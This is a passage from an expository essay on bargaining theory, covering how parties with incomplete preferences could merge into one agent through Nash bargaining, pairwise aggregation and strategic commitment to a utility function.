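g = 10 − 10(1 − w)², h = 10 − 10w².

This is the best bundle available to it by its own utility function. At w = 0.5, for instance, it produces (7.5, 7.5). A party whose own weight is a then gains

3 − 10a(1 − a) − 10(w − a)²

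compared with (7, 7), so it wants the merged agent's weight to be as close as possible to its own. If the parties are complete, with weights 0.3 and 0.7, the Nash solution is w = 0.5, and each gains half a unit of utility.

Suppose the parties have the ranges 0.2–0.4 and 0.6–0.8, as in earlier examples. The table gives the Nash solution for some of the utility functions they could use.

| First party's function | Second party at 0.6 | Second party at 0.7 | Second party at 0.8 |
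|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | w = 0.46 | w = 0.49 | w = 0.50 |
| 0.3 | w = 0.47 | w = 0.50 | w = 0.51 |
| 0.4 | w = 0.50 | w = 0.53 | w = 0.54 |

There is a range of solutions, from 0.46 to 0.54, instead of a single one. Nash's third condition doesn't narrow this range, because a party's utility functions differ in more than their scale. The best-known rival solution, by Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky, divides the gains in proportion to the most that each party could have gained, and it also needs a single utility function for each party.

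For any pair of functions, the Nash solution determines the weights that Harsanyi's theorem leaves open. The merged agent maximizes the sum of the parties' utilities, each divided by that party's gain. In the top left cell, the first party gains about 0.73 and the second 0.40, so the first gets about 35 percent of the weight. As a result, w is 0.46 there instead of 0.4, the midpoint between the two functions.

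### What has been proved?

Most of the relevant theorems concern games in general. In a *Nash equilibrium*, which is different from the Nash bargaining solution, no player prefers to change strategy while the others keep theirs. Bade (2005), in *Nash equilibrium in games with incomplete preferences*, proved that a combination of strategies is an equilibrium of a game with incomplete preferences exactly when it is an equilibrium for at least one way of completing the players' preferences.

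A completion keeps all of a player's strict preferences, so a player who has no better strategy under the completion also has none under their original preferences. Conversely, if a player strictly prefers no other strategy to their current one, some completion ranks the current one at the top. When each player's preferences can be represented by several concave utility functions, it is enough to consider weighted sums of those functions. For example, a firm may care about profits and sales without having settled how to trade one for the other, and each way of weighting the two gives an ordinary game with complete preferences.

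Bade's theorem therefore also leads to a set of solutions, which can be large. When a player has gaps in its preferences, fewer changes of strategy are strict improvements for it, so more combinations of strategies are stable. Economists usually narrow down equilibria by adding requirements such as robustness to small mistakes, but a review of *Nash equilibrium in games with incomplete preferences* reports that this approach looks less promising here than hoped.

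A player that can't rank its equilibrium strategy against another also has no clear reason to stay at the equilibrium (Kokkala, Poropudas and Virtanen, 2015). In *Rationalizable Strategies in Games With Incomplete Preferences*, they instead assume only that players avoid any strategy that is worse than another whatever the opponents might do, and that everyone knows this about everyone else. They prove that when a player fills some of the gaps in its preferences, these assumptions may rule out more strategies but never allow new ones, for any player. Completing one's preferences can thus make a game more predictable, which matters to a party that wants its opponents to take its demands seriously.

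Work on bargaining with several criteria comes closer to the problem of merging. Kruś (2013), in *Computer-based Support in Multicriteria Bargaining with Use of the Generalized Nash Solution*, considers two parties who each judge an agreement by several criteria and refuse any loss on any of them. A computer acts as mediator:

1. Each party looks at what it could get if the other stayed at its disagreement point, and picks the result it likes best.
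2. The computer measures each party's progress from the disagreement point towards the result it picked. Progress is a single number, so the computer can find the agreement that maximizes the product of the two.
3. It proposes a step towards this agreement. The parties may then change their picks, and the process repeats.

The method produces one agreement because the first step makes each party decide how to trade off its criteria against one another. In effect, each party completes its preferences as far as the negotiation requires, though it can change its mind between rounds.

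*The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions* (Nakada and Nakamura, 2025) studies an indecisive arbitrator instead of indecisive parties. The arbitrator may be unsure how much bargaining power each party should have. When bargaining power is unequal, the Nash solution maximizes the product of the parties' gains, with each gain raised to an exponent equal to that party's bargaining weight. The arbitrator could consider a set of possible weights and reject an agreement only if another one is better under all of them. If the parties with complete preferences at 0.3 and 0.7 could each have between a third and two thirds of the bargaining power, the arbitrator would not reject any w from about 0.47 to 0.53.

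Nakada and Nakamura prove that weakening one of the usual conditions for the Nash solution yields a broader class of rules of this kind. Under the usual condition, if a rule permits two agreements, adding a third can't exclude only one of them. But suppose an arbitrator can't rank an equal agreement against an unequal one with a higher total, and a better equal agreement becomes available. It would be natural to drop the old equal agreement and keep the unequal one. For every rule in the class, there is still some weighted Nash solution whose choices the rule always permits, much as Aumann's theorem guarantees that an agent with incomplete preferences has at least one utility function that fits them.

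Little has been written on bargaining between parties whose own preferences are incomplete. There seems to be no theorem that derives a bargaining solution from axioms when each party has a set of utility functions, as Nash did for parties with complete preferences. Kokkala and colleagues mention one earlier paper, by Monroy and others (2009), that uses sets of weights in bargaining. *Multi-party negotiation with preferences rather than utilities* (Delecroix, Morge and colleagues, 2016) presents a procedure in which agents with incomplete preferences exchange offers on a single issue. It proves that the procedure always ends in agreement, and that the agreement is fair if the agents are cooperative, which parties to a merger may not be.

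### Building a merger from pairs

With many parties, it may be easier to negotiate in pairs than all at once. Baucells and Shapley found a condition under which a few agreements between pairs determine the weights for everyone. They assume that each party has complete preferences but that a coalition's preferences may be incomplete. Their *Extended Pareto* rule requires that if two disjoint coalitions both weakly prefer x to y, their union does too, and that the union's preference is strict if either coalition's is.

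Suppose there are three goods, with amounts (g, h, k), and each of three parties cares about only one of them. The first and second parties agree that, as a pair, they will value one unit of g as much as two of h. The second and third agree to value one unit of h as much as three of k.

Consider losing one unit of g and gaining two of h. The first pair is indifferent to this change, and so is the third party, because k stays the same. By Extended Pareto, all three together are indifferent. By the same reasoning, they are indifferent to losing two units of h and gaining six of k. Combining the two changes shows that the whole group must value one unit of g as much as six of k. Its utility function is therefore 6g + 3h + k, up to scale, although the three never negotiated as a group.

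This also fixes the terms between the first and third parties, if that pair has complete preferences. Suppose they had agreed to count one unit of g as equal to only four of k. The pair would then strictly prefer to exchange one unit of g for six of k. The second party is indifferent to the exchange, so the whole group would have to strictly prefer it, which contradicts the group's indifference. Baucells and Shapley call this consistency requirement "no arbitrage", because exchange rates between currencies must be consistent in the same way to prevent anyone from profiting by trading in a circle.

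In general, n parties need only n − 1 agreements between pairs, as long as these connect everyone. For twenty parties, 19 of the 190 possible pairs are enough. *Coalition preferences with individual prospects* (Baucells and Samet, 2018) extends the result to agreements within larger coalitions that share members, provided that for each party there are two options between which only that party has a preference.

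The two-goods example shows why some such condition is necessary. *Aggregation of Models, Choices, Beliefs, and Preferences* (Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi 2021) gives a numerical counterexample that we can read as three parties with w = 0, 0.5 and 1. The first and second parties form a pair with w = 0.25, the second and third a pair with w = 0.75, and the first and third a pair with w = 0.375. All three together have w = 0.4375. The first two pairs weight their members equally, so by no arbitrage the first and third parties should also have equal weight, but their weights are in the ratio 5 to 3. Extended Pareto still holds, because 0.4375 lies between the values for the two parts however we split the group. With only two goods, there are too few possible trades to reveal the inconsistency.

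If one of the pairs is undecided, the chain only limits the whole group's trade-off between g and k to a range. Suppose the second and third parties count a unit of h as anything from two to four units of k. The whole group may then count a unit of g as anything from four to eight units of k, and its preferences may be complete or incomplete.

Separate negotiations need not satisfy the consistency requirement either. If each pair used the Nash solution, the weights would depend on that pair's gains. If the first party gains twice as much as the second, and the second gains three times as much as the third, consistency requires the first to gain six times as much as the third in their own negotiation, but nothing ensures this. Agreements between two of the pairs would fix the third pair's terms, so parties have a reason to negotiate early. Because the theorems assume complete individual preferences,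 parties with incomplete preferences would have to settle on a utility function before they could use them.

### Does it pay to settle on a utility function first?

Suppose the second party has complete preferences with a weight of 0.7 and makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer of a weight w for the merged agent. The first party's range is still 0.2–0.4, and it gets (7, 7) if it refuses. Which offers it accepts depends on its choice rule.

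| What the first party does | Highest w it accepts |
|---|---|
| Accepts unless (7, 7) is strictly better | 0.64 |
| Acts on the completion with weight 0.3 | 0.60 |
| Accepts only if no function in its set loses | 0.57 |
| Acts on the completion with weight 0.2 | 0.57 |

The second party will offer the highest w that the first accepts, so a first party that accepts any offer that is not worse gets the worst deal. All of its utility functions rank w = 0.57 above w = 0.64, since none puts a weight above 0.4 on the first good. It therefore has a clear reason to commit in advance to the completion with weight 0.2, provided the second party learns of the commitment before making the offer. A party that refuses any offer that makes it worse off by even one of its utility functions has no such reason, because it already refuses every offer that this completion would refuse.

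The order of moves matters too. If the second party has irrevocably offered w = 0.6 before the first commits, a commitment to 0.2 only ends the negotiation. Compared with accepting, this leaves the first party 0.2 units of utility worse off by the function with weight 0.4, and 0.2 units better off by the function with weight 0.2. If the first party makes the offer instead, it proposes w = 0.4 whichever of its own functions it uses, because that is the lowest value the second accepts, so commitment gains it nothing.

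Under the Nash solution, both parties have a reason to commit. Every value in the earlier table lies between 0.4 and 0.6, so a lower w is better by all of the first party's functions and a higher w is better by all of the second's. Whatever the other does, the first party does best by committing to 0.2 and the second by committing to 0.8. If only the first can commit and the second acts on 0.6, w falls to 0.46. If both commit, w is 0.5, the same as if both had chosen their middle functions or both had chosen their most accommodating ones.

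The pull would be stronger if the parties had set equal weights beforehand. If the second party were at 0.6, the first party's move from 0.4 to 0.2 would then lower w from 0.5 to 0.4. The Nash solution reduces this effect because it gives less weight to a party that appears to gain more.

A cautious party can also protect itself without committing. If the parties use the Nash solution but measure the first party's gain by whichever of its functions gains least, then w = 0.5 whichever completion from 0.6 to 0.8 the second party commits to. This is because the first party's function with weight 0.2 gains least when w is above 0.5, and its function with weight 0.4 gains least when w is below 0.5. The protection depends on how the functions are scaled, since a different function may gain least after rescaling. The first party also gives up the chance to pull w below 0.5 when the second party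 is accommodating.

### Settling a question or misstating it?

Economists have studied a similar problem for parties with complete preferences who may misstate them. *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* (Sobel, 1981) analyses two agents who divide several goods by a bargaining solution such as Nash's and choose strategically which utility functions to report. *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* (Kıbrıs, 2002) reviews and extends the results. If everyone knows how the agents rank sure outcomes, they can misstate only their attitudes to risk. Under the Nash solution, each agent does best to appear as willing to take risks as its ranking allows. If there is only one good, they then get equal shares.

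If the rankings are private too, there is no longer one best report. But in some equilibria, all the agents report the market prices as their fixed exchange rates between goods, and each ends up with what it would have bought at those prices. This may be a reasonable way to divide a stock of goods, but it would be a poor basis for a merged agent. The merged agent would inherit prices that suit one stock and might match nobody's preferences once the stock changed.

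The first party in the example doesn't have to misstate anything, because it finds a weight of 0.2 reasonable and settling on that weight is a legitimate way to complete its preferences. A rule against false reports would therefore not prevent strategic completion, and the other party could hardly tell whether the decision was strategic.

A party that can't bind itself may send a representative who is hard to satisfy. In *Strategic delegation in Nash bargaining*, Kirstein (2024) finds that the best contract for such a representative offers a small share of any agreement and a large reward if the negotiation fails. Under this contract, the representative's bargaining skill makes no difference.

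Strategic completion can also remove indecision that the parties share. If their ranges are 0.2–0.6 and 0.4–0.8, the Pareto* principle would require the merged agent to keep every weight from 0.4 to 0.6. But if the parties first commit to 0.2 and 0.8, their preferences become complete, and Pareto* then allows them to form a complete agent with w = 0.5.

In this case, however, the commitment is not clearly in their interest. A w above 0.5 would be better according to the first party's function with weight 0.6, so the party as a whole has a preferential gap between lowering w and leaving it alone. A party that acts only when the result is no worse according to any of its functions would not commit, but a party that allows itself any option that isn't worse overall might.

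A merger is more likely to eliminate the parties' shared indecision when that indecision is unrelated to their dispute. In the earlier example with a third good, the parties disagree about the first two goods but are both undecided about the value of the third. To use the Nash solution, each must name a complete utility function, including a value for the third good. The merged agent then has a definite value for that good that neither party had any reason to choose. The parties can avoid this by committing only on the first two goods and leaving the value of the third open.
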